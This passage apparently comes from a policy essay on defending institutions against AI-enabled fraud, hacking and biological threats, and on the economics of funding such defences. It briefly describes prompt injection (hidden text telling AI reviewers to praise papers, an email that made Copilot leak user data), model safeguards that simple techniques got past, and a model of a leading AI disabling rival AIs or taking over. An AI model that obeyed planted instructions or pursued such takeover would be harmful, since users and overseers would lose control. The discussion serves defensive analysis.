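The most direct way to replace lost effort is to charge money. Suppose each false claim to the benefits office has a 1 per cent chance of winning $2,000, so it is worth $20 on average. If the office takes a $25 deposit and keeps it whenever it catches a fraud, the fraudster loses an average of $24.75 in deposits per claim, which is $4.75 more than the claim is worth, and so has no reason to apply. Honest applicants get their deposit back, but they need $25 up front, and people who need benefits are especially likely not to have it. If the office waives the deposit for anyone who claims to be poor, fraudsters will avoid it by having their agents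 make that claim.

A fee also filters people by wealth as much as by honesty. Charging $5 for each public comment would have added $100,000 to the cost of the air-quality campaign. An industry might willingly pay that for a favourable vote, while a tenant with one comment to make might stay silent. Fees don't always keep numbers down, either. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, yet filings by people without lawyers still nearly doubled.

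### Proof of personhood

An institution could instead allow each person one application or comment. That requires proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. A passport check would do this but would end anonymity. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to preserve anonymity.

An issuer checks once that someone is a person and has no credential yet. The person's phone then stores a secret key. Whenever the person comments, the phone combines the key with the agency's name to produce a number and a mathematical proof that the number came from some valid key. The same person always gets the same number at the same agency, so the agency can easily spot a second comment. Another agency sees a different number for that person, so the two agencies can't use the numbers to link the person's comments.

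People can still sell or lend their credentials. At $10 each, 20,000 credentials would cost a campaign $200,000. The issuer could also abuse its power by inventing people or refusing to register the government's critics. In a 2023 essay on World, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are unique, Buterin raised both problems and recommended relying on several different systems instead of one. Having several issuers would make exclusion less likely, but a person could then collect a credential from each.

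Any test meant to screen out fake applicants will also exclude some honest people. In June 2025 the US Department of Education responded to fake students by requiring some first-time applicants for aid to show government ID, in person or on a live video call. That is a serious obstacle for a student who has lost her ID or has no reliable internet connection.

### Rules and identifiers for agents

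Under a California law signed on 30 September 2026, AI systems do not count as "persons" who may request public records or comment on regulations (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own dealings with government if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person took part.

That last rule fits the air-quality case if someone can prove the forgery. The rest of the law is harder to apply. The law lets agencies check for AI with verification tools from an earlier transparency law. But California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis written before the bill passed, describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, and most comments are text. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected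 that officials would have to question people to find out who had used AI. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, so such questions could end their anonymity. An official could also dismiss an unwelcome records request by declaring that a machine had sent it. A journalist may have a good reason to send the same request to 400 cities, even though an ordinary person would send far fewer.

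Another approach is to give every agent an identifier. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* suggests a universal system, similar to internet addresses. An agency that received 10,000 requests from one agent could block it or contact its owner, who might be legally liable. But, as with Brin's scheme, criminals won't register their agents. An agency would have to refuse unregistered agents, but these can pretend to be human. Agent identifiers therefore work much better alongside proof of personhood. Identifiers also leave a trail, which could expose a whistleblower whose agent contacts a regulator.

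### AI that sorts the cases

Officials can use AI to deal with hostile agents. The benefits office received 90 honest applications and 30 false ones a day. If AI picked out all the false ones, and an official could confirm each in a tenth of the usual time, the day's work would equal 93 ordinary applications, and the queue would stop growing. But if the AI also led officials to reject 2 per cent of honest applicants, they would wrongly reject 450 people a year. Those people would need a way to appeal to a human, and attackers could flood the appeals process too.

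Attackers can also hide instructions in documents that an AI model will read. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers from 14 institutions with instructions, hidden in white or tiny text, telling any AI reviewer to praise them. An office that relies on one model to sort cases could let through thousands of claims that use the same trick.

Courts should not sort cases by whether AI wrote them. The detector that Shah and Levy used wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI. But ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that federal courts receive roughly 300,000 civil lawsuits each year, and at that rate the detector would wrongly flag about 375 of them. More importantly, even a correct flag is weak evidence about a case's merit. Judges did not dismiss nearly four in ten of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study,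 so a court that threw out every flagged complaint would turn away many people with a case worth hearing.

### A personal AI on the user's side

The kind of personal AI that Buterin recommends could listen to a call from someone claiming to be a grandson in trouble, notice the request for urgent payment, and suggest hanging up and calling the grandson's usual number. It could also check a politician's statistics or help someone answer a 30-page legal threat. People who can't afford lawyers would gain the most.

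There is some evidence that AI can talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these people took part in a study and let the chatbot argue with them. Someone in the middle of a scam may ignore a chatbot that warns them, or switch it off.

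A useful guardian also needs access to its user's calls, messages and perhaps bank account, which makes it a valuable target. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak its user's private data, even if the user never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. If the guardian's maker earns money from advertising, the guardian may not warn the user about the advertisers. An independent, open-weight assistant that runs on the user's own device avoids some of these problems, but the user has to keep it up to date.

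### Community fact-checking

On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes and rate one another's. A simple majority vote would be easy to flood, so X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its software models each rating as:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note suits the rater's general outlook. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal across outlooks, and X generally shows a note only if iₙ is at least about 0.4. If a thousand fake accounts with one outlook praise a note, the software attributes most of their praise to fᵤ × fₙ, so it raises iₙ little. An attacker can have more success with agents that spend months posing as members of both camps, so this remedy also depends partly on proof of personhood.

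The notes reduce sharing, but they usually appear late. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement with and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that posts got about 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appeared, but only about 12 per cent fewer over their whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened. The method also withholds a true note if one camp refuses to accept it.

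### Markets of agents

All these remedies protect an institution or a person from what reaches them. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose also regulating the places where agents deal with one another. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a network of specialised agents that buy services from each other, with no single agent capable of everything. Testing each agent alone would then miss what the network can do. They propose markets partly sealed off from the wider economy, in which every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, a reputation that is hard to fake, and records that auditors can inspect.

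Limits on transactions, like those on stock exchanges, would stop a sudden failure from spreading. After American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, regulators strengthened the rules that pause trading when prices fall too fast. A pause gives people time to investigate, but it also delays honest traders, so market operators have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

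Markets also need to limit what a good reputation allows an agent to do. If an agent can earn a trusted rating with $1,000 worth of honest work and then steal $10,000 in one transaction, fraudsters will do the work. If the market caps transactions at $500 until the agent has earned more trust, a single theft would be unprofitable. Honest newcomers face the same cap, so a small business with a new agent would struggle to compete with established rivals.

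The proposal is largely untested, and it addresses dangers among agents inside a market more than attacks from outside. An agent can flood a court or phone a pensioner without joining a regulated market. But attackers often need to rent computing power, buy stolen data or move money, and those steps would become slower and more expensive if the main suppliers dealt only with identifiable agents.

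## Can defenders stay ahead of attackers for long enough?

Most of the defences described so far don't yet exist on the scale a country would need, and much depends on how long people have to build them. They usually have some time, because the first AI model with a dangerous ability tends to belong to a large developer, which can share the model with defenders before anyone else has an equivalent. The defender's lead is the time between defenders gaining a capability and attackers gaining it.

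The lead ends because any given capability gets cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching last year's best model falls quickly. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, models that run on consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

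### Finding, building and installing

A defence is ready in time if:

lead > time to find the weakness + time to build the protection + time to install it

Suppose the lead is six months, or about 180 days. Defenders use the new model to find a flaw in a program in 10 days, write and test a repair in 20, and get it onto most computers in another 60. They finish in 90 days, with 90 to spare. A clinic that takes a year to install the same repair finishes on day 395, so it is exposed for about seven months after the lead ends.

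Upgrading building ventilation takes much longer. If a country needs a year to agree on a standard and find the money, and its contractors can then refit 10 per cent of buildings a year, the work takes 11 years. A six-month lead would run out before the contractors started on the first building. To finish in time, the country would have to begin ten and a half years before any developer had the dangerous model.

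Work on slow defences has to start before there is proof that a capability exists. Portable filters and stockpiled respirators could cover part of the gap until those defences are ready, because people can buy them within months, provided the factories' output isn't already going to other countries.

### Repairs that reveal the flaw

A software repair also starts a second, much shorter race, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, whose code is public. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. They gave it repairs that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each took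 at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

Firefox releases updates weekly, so even someone who installs every update at once can be exposed for days. But the team spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials for the experiment, and about as much on Google's Chrome browser without breaking it. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed another flaw that nobody had published, which Mozilla has since repaired.

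Ament and colleagues advise developers to ship repairs faster and keep them private until they ship, but secrecy offers limited protection. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla ordinarily withholds detailed bug reports for several months after a repair to protect people who update slowly, but the repaired code is public. Even without the source code, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model built eight complete attacks when given 21 repairs to the core of Windows.

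### When the attacker is ahead

In these examples the defenders get the new capability first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the opposite case, in which the most advanced AI wants to disable its rivals. They call the question of whether one power or several will remain the polarity problem. Their answer depends on three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how far the second AI lags behind it, and how long the second AI then needs to prepare a defence. Both AIs survive if:

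attack time > lag + defence time

In the model, initial development takes the same time for both AIs, so it doesn't affect the result. The table gives some examples in days.

| Attack time | Lag | Defence time | Lag + defence | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 18 | Both |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 35 | The leader |
| 30 | 40 | 3 | 43 | The leader |
| 6 | 60 | 3 | 63 | The leader |

Several powers survive only if attacks are slow compared with both the lag and the defence, and the second row shows that even this isn't always enough. If the times in the first row are averages with an uncertainty of a few days, the leader's chance of winning outright is still only about 0.3 per cent. But in another example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or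 more. They tentatively think attacks will probably be quicker to prepare than defences.

More rivals make outright victory harder, because the leader has to finish its attack before each of them finishes its defence. Suppose the attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 15, and three rivals are 2, 10 and 40 days behind the leader. The first two are ready on days 17 and 25 and survive, but the third would not be ready until day 55, so it is defeated. An AI that isn't sure it is in the lead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. But the two philosophers acknowledge that encouraging more AI projects makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build such AIs, or to catch a dangerous one in time.

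The model assumes that an attack either disables a rival for good or fails, and that AIs don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that it fits a conflict between AIs and humans, which they expect to look more like an ordinary war. The model also has little bearing on attackers who only want to do damage, since they don't need to beat every rival.

It does improve the first inequality, however. If the leader defends and the laggard attacks, the defence holds when:

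lead + attack time > defence time

Defenders also have the time it takes attackers to turn a new capability into an attack. For the Firefox attacks, that was at most two days. For a biological attack, it could be many months of laboratory work, which is another reason to make materials hard to obtain.

### Is six months too long?

In the discussion of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how far a friendly AI could fall behind a hostile one and still defend against it. Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly AI could prepare for any particular attack, such as a plague, and install countermeasures fast enough. But he thought one that was six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI might think of a plan the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the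 leader while AI was rapidly improving itself. Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, since both a takeover and building physical defences would take years.

Suppose a hostile AI needs 36 months to build the factories and robots for a takeover, and a friendly AI six months behind needs 24 months to build defences. The friendly AI finishes in month 30, six months before the attack is ready. If its defences also take 36 months, it finishes in month 42, which is too late. Slow construction therefore supports Davidson's argument only if it delays the attack at least six months more than the defence. It doesn't help defenders against an attack that requires no construction, such as a month-long campaign to hack power stations. Kokotajlo's worry about an unforeseen plan is harder to fit into this comparison, because defenders wouldn't know to start building a defence against it.

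Davidson and Kokotajlo may also disagree about how much progress fits into six months. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the present rate. In an example from Bostrom, quoted by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. At that point, a rival six months behind would still be three months away from driving most of its own improvement. Davidson's view is more persuasive if factories remain the slowest step, and Kokotajlo's is more persuasive if an AI can win with software. Kokotajlo agrees that defenders will be in a better position if advanced AI takes longer to arrive.

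### How far behind are open-weight models?

For ordinary criminals in 2026, the relevant lag is between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. An open-weight model could meet this standard with a slightly lower score. When Epoch required a higher score than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

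Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers train them harder on the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't release all of their best models, though the unreleased ones help defenders only if the developers let defenders use them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in simulated company networks. One exercise had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the long exercises, it matched a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the long exercises weaker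 evidence because it had fewer of them, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on the stricter standard) |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates don't show a clear trend, but none is longer than ten months. They measure how long ago the abilities of current open-weight models first appeared, but defenders need to know how long it will be before attackers get today's best abilities. In April 2026 two closed models, including Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's mid-2026 tests could not show how soon open-weight models would match those jumps. CAISI, a US government centre that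 tests AI, found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

GLM-5.3 was released a few weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the new model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in one test it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning people about a free rival. Their account is still broadly consistent with the independent estimates, though Epoch's latest estimate puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind.

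Z.ai's safeguards don't add much to defenders' lead. Simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time in tests by Fasano and colleagues, and Ament's team never triggered a refusal.

Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run, too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could attempt about 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with V4-Pro. The software developer jyn (2026) writes in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 runs on hardware that costs $5,000 to $15,000, where no company can monitor its use.

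Releasing a dangerous model doesn't immediately lead to disaster. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. His observation counts against the most alarming predictions, but attackers often take longer than a month to exploit a published flaw, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

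### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can give defenders a longer lead by letting them use a model before the public can. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the project's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. OpenAI gives trusted defenders early access through a similar programme, Daybreak.

Firefox shows how much a well-staffed project can do with early access to a new AI model. An earlier Claude model helped find 22 security flaws in it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 in a single release. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

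Five months later, GLM-5.3 still broke into six Firefox versions in a row. Mozilla had used its lead about as well as anyone could expect, and Firefox was safer as a result but still vulnerable. Volunteer projects with a backlog of unrepaired flaws will have gained much less from the same months.

A developer also has to decide how many organisations to trust with early access. If each has a 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and over 99 per cent with 500. A short list is safer but leaves out most hospitals and water companies. The damage from a leaked account is limited, because the developer still runs the model and can cut the intruder off, which it couldn't do if somebody had stolen the model itself. One compromise is to give early access mainly to the people who maintain widely used software,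 since their repairs protect everyone who installs them.

### Leaving attack material out of the training

A developer that wants to publish its model can try to make it worse at attacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released for download in November 2026. Shortly before the release, Ament and colleagues thought, based on early test results, that the model might still be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of attack they had tested.

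Even if a model fails more often after such a removal, an attacker can often try again. Suppose the removal cuts an attack's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twice will still succeed at least once 96 per cent of the time.

Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on attack material again. In cybersecurity, the method therefore probably gives defenders only a little more time. It may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but a result about hacking can't establish that.

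### What to do with the time

Toner thinks dangerous capabilities eventually spread, and that trying to prevent this indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls that work less and less well. She calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to make society harder to hurt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling which AI systems people build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and obstructs good uses along with bad ones.

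For cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large programme to train and support the companies that run critical infrastructure, incentives to build the newest models into defensive software, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against whole classes of disease. She offers these only as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

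She proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release by months or years, which she supports as long as nobody treats the delay as permanent. Researchers can also predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biology, so that people start work on defences sooner. For a defence that takes years, such as ventilation, an earlier warning would help more than any delay in release that now seems likely. A forecast five years ahead would allow the country in the earlier example to refit 40 per cent of its buildings before the capability appeared, while six more months of delay would add 5 per cent.

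Toner admits that this strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also does not claim that adaptation will work against AIs that try to take over by themselves, since people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

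Toner's argument is strongest for defences that people would want anyway, such as better backups or cleaner air, because nobody has to predict the date of an attack to justify them. It is less reassuring about a capability that could kill millions of people and has no adequate defence yet. Delaying such a capability might be worthwhile even if that only postponed the danger, and her case for limited delays allows for this.

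### Does more computing power win?

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* suggests that defenders could stay safe even after attackers' models become as good as theirs. If more computing power produces more intelligence, and good actors have far more computing power than bad actors, the good actors can out-think the bad ones. A much more intelligent player can predict an opponent's strategy, apart from any random choices, and has moves the opponent doesn't know about. Barak concludes that many kinds of conflict could come to favour defence if good actors use their computing power wisely.

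That condition is demanding. Suppose attackers hold a share a of the world's computing power and put all of it into attacks. Good actors hold the rest, use a fraction f of it for defence, and spread that equally over k targets that each need separate protection. If a unit of computing power is worth the same to both sides, the defenders outmatch the attackers at every target when:

f × (1 − a) / k > a

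If attackers have 1 per cent of the resources, defenders have 99 times as much. But if defenders use only 1 per cent of their share for defence, the attackers can slightly outmatch them even when there is only one target to protect. If defenders use 10 per cent, they can protect nine separate targets, even if the attackers concentrate everything on one. Nine is far too few if every hospital needs its own protection, but it may be plenty if the targets are widely used programs, because repairing a program protects every hospital that runs it.

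Defenders benefit greatly when attackers are divided. If 1,000 rival attackers share that 1 per cent of computing power equally and never help one another, defenders who use 10 per cent of their own can outmatch any single attacker at each of up to 9,899 targets. This is a good argument for preferring many small attackers, but it weakens if they share what they find, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did.

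Extra computing power also shortens some delays much more than others. It can help defenders find a flaw or design an air filter faster, but electricians still have to install the filter. And a hospital gains nothing from a technology company's computing power unless the company uses some of it on the hospital's behalf.

Barak also warns that attackers may adopt new tools sooner than defenders do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who similarly says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

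## Who would build and pay for the defences, and how could they be tested?

A hospital that keeps ransomware gangs out also protects its patients, its suppliers and other hospitals on the same network. They don't pay for this protection, so the hospital has little reason to consider their gains. If better security costs $100,000 a year and saves the hospital $60,000 and everyone else $90,000, society would gain $50,000, but the hospital would lose $40,000. Murphy and Stone note that a company that leaks its customers' details is rarely liable for what the leak costs them. They also report that companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

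Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying. How badly a society undersupplies a public good depends on how people's contributions combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished cases where the amount supplied depends on the total of all contributions, only the smallest, or only the largest.

### Sewage, networks and vaccines

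Towns' contributions to disease monitoring mostly add up, because each extra sewage testing site improves the chance of an early warning. Imagine that another site costs $100,000 a year and is worth $30,000 to each of ten towns. The site is worth $300,000 in total, but no town will pay $100,000 to get $30,000. If one of the towns is a large city that gains $150,000, it will pay and the others will benefit for free. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves a general version of this, in which whoever gets the most benefit per dollar provides all the protection, and stops when more is no longer worthwhile for them alone. A tax of $10,000 on each town would cover the cost of the site, so this kind of defence needs a public budget.

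A network is often only as secure as its least secure member. Suppose an intruder who gets into any one of ten connected hospitals can reach the other nine. A security upgrade is worth $80,000 to each hospital, but only if all ten adopt it. Nine can upgrade for $50,000 each. The tenth has old computers and would have to pay $100,000, so it refuses, and the others would waste their money by upgrading without it. If the nine gave it $3,000 each, it would gain $7,000 from the upgrade and they would gain $27,000 each. In this case, the hospitals need a common standard and a subsidy for whichever of them finds it hardest to meet.

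Success in vaccine design depends mostly on the best single effort. If a design costs $1 billion and is worth $400 million to each of ten countries, none will pay for it alone, although together they would make a net gain of $3 billion. Ten separate programmes would waste money, but a single one might fail. If each programme has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, two have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one vaccine, and three have about a 94 per cent chance. A joint fund that backs a few competing teams therefore makes more sense than a rule that every country must contribute a design.

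Hirshleifer's theory implies that the shortfall in protection is smallest in the weakest-link case and largest in the best-shot case. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments that strongly support this. Someone who slacks in a weakest-link group lowers their own protection too, whereas in a best-shot group they can hope that somebody else will do the work. But Varian shows that if members' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive.

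Many defences fall under more than one of these cases. Writing a software repair is a best-shot problem, since one good repair serves everyone, but installing it across a shared network is a weakest-link problem. If a government pays only for writing repairs, some organisations will still be slow to install them, and attackers prefer those targets. Monitoring for outbreaks is also partly a weakest-link problem, because an outbreak can start in a country with no sewage-monitoring sites.

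### Making somebody liable

Courts could make people pay for the harm they do to others. Buterin considers holding liable an AI's users, the deployers who offer it as a service, or the developers who build it. He likes user liability because users decide what the AI does. It would also give companies less reason to keep models closed or watch their customers. Some users may be too poor or anonymous to sue, but Buterin answers that the average customer isn't, so developers would still want to sell products that don't expose customers to lawsuits. This works for careless businesses but does little about ransomware gangs, because they won't appear in court.

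Deployers and developers are easier to find and usually have more money. But an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer has no deployer, and its developer can't control what the criminal does with it. Buterin would accept that gap. He would let developers build things they don't control, but require those who keep control to use part of it for public purposes.

His more unusual proposal is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Everyone with a server or a laboratory machine would then have a reason to secure it, and nobody would have to identify the attacker. However, owners can't lose more than they have. Suppose a clinic with $500,000 in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year that hijackers will use its computers to do $100 million of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the clinic's expected loss is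 only $5,000, so the law gives it no reason to spend more than $5,000 a year on security.

Varian's analysis suggests a way to improve Buterin's proposal. In the weakest-link case, a rule that one party must always compensate the other fails, because the party that expects compensation has no reason to be careful. Under a negligence rule, which works better, a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it have to pay. Owners whose machines were hijacked would then owe nothing if they had, for example, installed updates within two weeks and required a second check at login.

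Varian also models a contest between one attacker and one defender, which shows why liability might matter more as attacks get cheaper. Let c be the defender's cost for each unit of effort and v the value to the defender of a working system, while d and w are the attacker's cost and prize. The attacker gives up when:

c / v < d / w

If a clinic's cost is $1,000 and its stake is $20,000, its ratio of cost to stake is 0.05. An attacker with a cost of $1,000 and a prize of $10,000 has a higher ratio, 0.1, and so stays away. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $200, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.02 and they attack. But if the clinic also had to pay for $80,000 of harm to its patients, its stake would rise to $100,000 and its ratio would fall to 0.01, so the attacker would stay away again. This works only if the clinic can afford the extra effort, and someone who attacks out of hatred may value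 the prize so highly that no realistic liability would help.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful technology. Buterin himself calls liability a stopgap, and notes that it doesn't restrain armies.

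Europe will soon provide some evidence, because EU countries must apply a new product liability directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. It exempts free open-source software developed outside a business. It covers only harm to individuals, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

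### When every policyholder claims at once

An insurer can replace a small chance of ruin with a predictable premium, and can refuse to cover a hospital that has no backups. Insurance works well when losses are independent. If 10,000 clinics each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million this year, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost certainly pay less than $140 million. If all 10,000 run the same program and there is a 1 per cent chance that one flaw costs each of them $1 million, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion on hand to cover the claims.

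Insurers exclude some of the losses for which a society most needs help. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties later settled. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' dedicated cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

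A government could cover losses above some threshold, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. It should require precautions in return, or taxpayers would subsidise carelessness. Even generous cover only pays for rebuilding, and can't supply enough engineers if every clinic needs them in the same week.

### Standards that small organisations can meet

Minimum standards suit weakest-link problems, but a town with one technician may be unable to comply. Putting the duty on suppliers is often cheaper, because one manufacturer can do work that thousands of customers would otherwise do separately. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to repair security flaws, normally for at least five years after sale. Most of the Act's duties start in December 2027.

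Shared services can cover much of the rest. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each hired a security specialist at $150,000 a year, the total would be $7.5 billion a year. One specialist for every 20 systems would cost $375 million a year. A shared team would also see the same attack at several sites and could warn the others, although it would be overstretched if attackers hit all 20 at once.

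The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) already warns thousands of American public bodies about cyberattacks and helps them respond. The federal government stopped funding it in September 2025, and it began to charge for membership. A fee tends to exclude the members who most need help, which is a problem when everyone's security depends on the least protected.

Open-source software has a different difficulty, because its users may not even know which small projects they depend on. Buterin has long promoted quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

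(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project receives $10,000, most of it from a matching fund, if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This rewards broad support, but someone with a hundred fake accounts can turn $100 into $10,000, so the method needs proof that each donor is a different person. Buterin also concedes that it favours projects that campaign well over obscure components.

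In his newer idea, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a program. Competing AI models estimate the answers for thousands of other pairs, and the combination of models that best agrees with the jurors determines the payments. This might get money to an unknown maintainer, but a model could also learn to give the answers jurors favour, even when those answers are wrong.

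### Choosing what to fund

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For attacks on infrastructure, their examples include international agreements to prosecute attackers, AI that finds and repairs flaws, and drills for restarting a power grid. They want societies to continually identify risks, compare possible responses, put the best ones in place, and measure whether they worked. They stress that deliberate planning matters. Pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and countries took decades to act on the known harms of smoking.

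They don't claim that their examples are the best options. The last step of the cycle, checking whether a defence worked, may be more useful than the examples, because governments often fund a defence and never find out. They also suggest paying organisations to look for society's vulnerabilities to AI, the way security firms look for flaws in a company's network.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make resilience their central policy, but they start from the view that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. They sort resilience policies into four groups, and the first three should help however AI develops. These three cover protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and developing early warnings and specific defences. The fourth group, which includes open models and several competing regulators, would spread power but could make a superintelligence harder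 to control, so they favour it cautiously.

One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but thinks the policy conclusions may still be right, because faster progress makes defence more urgent. People who disagree about the future can therefore agree on most of the list. They still disagree about the fourth group, and about how much to spend on defence before an attack shows it is needed.

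### What governments and companies have promised

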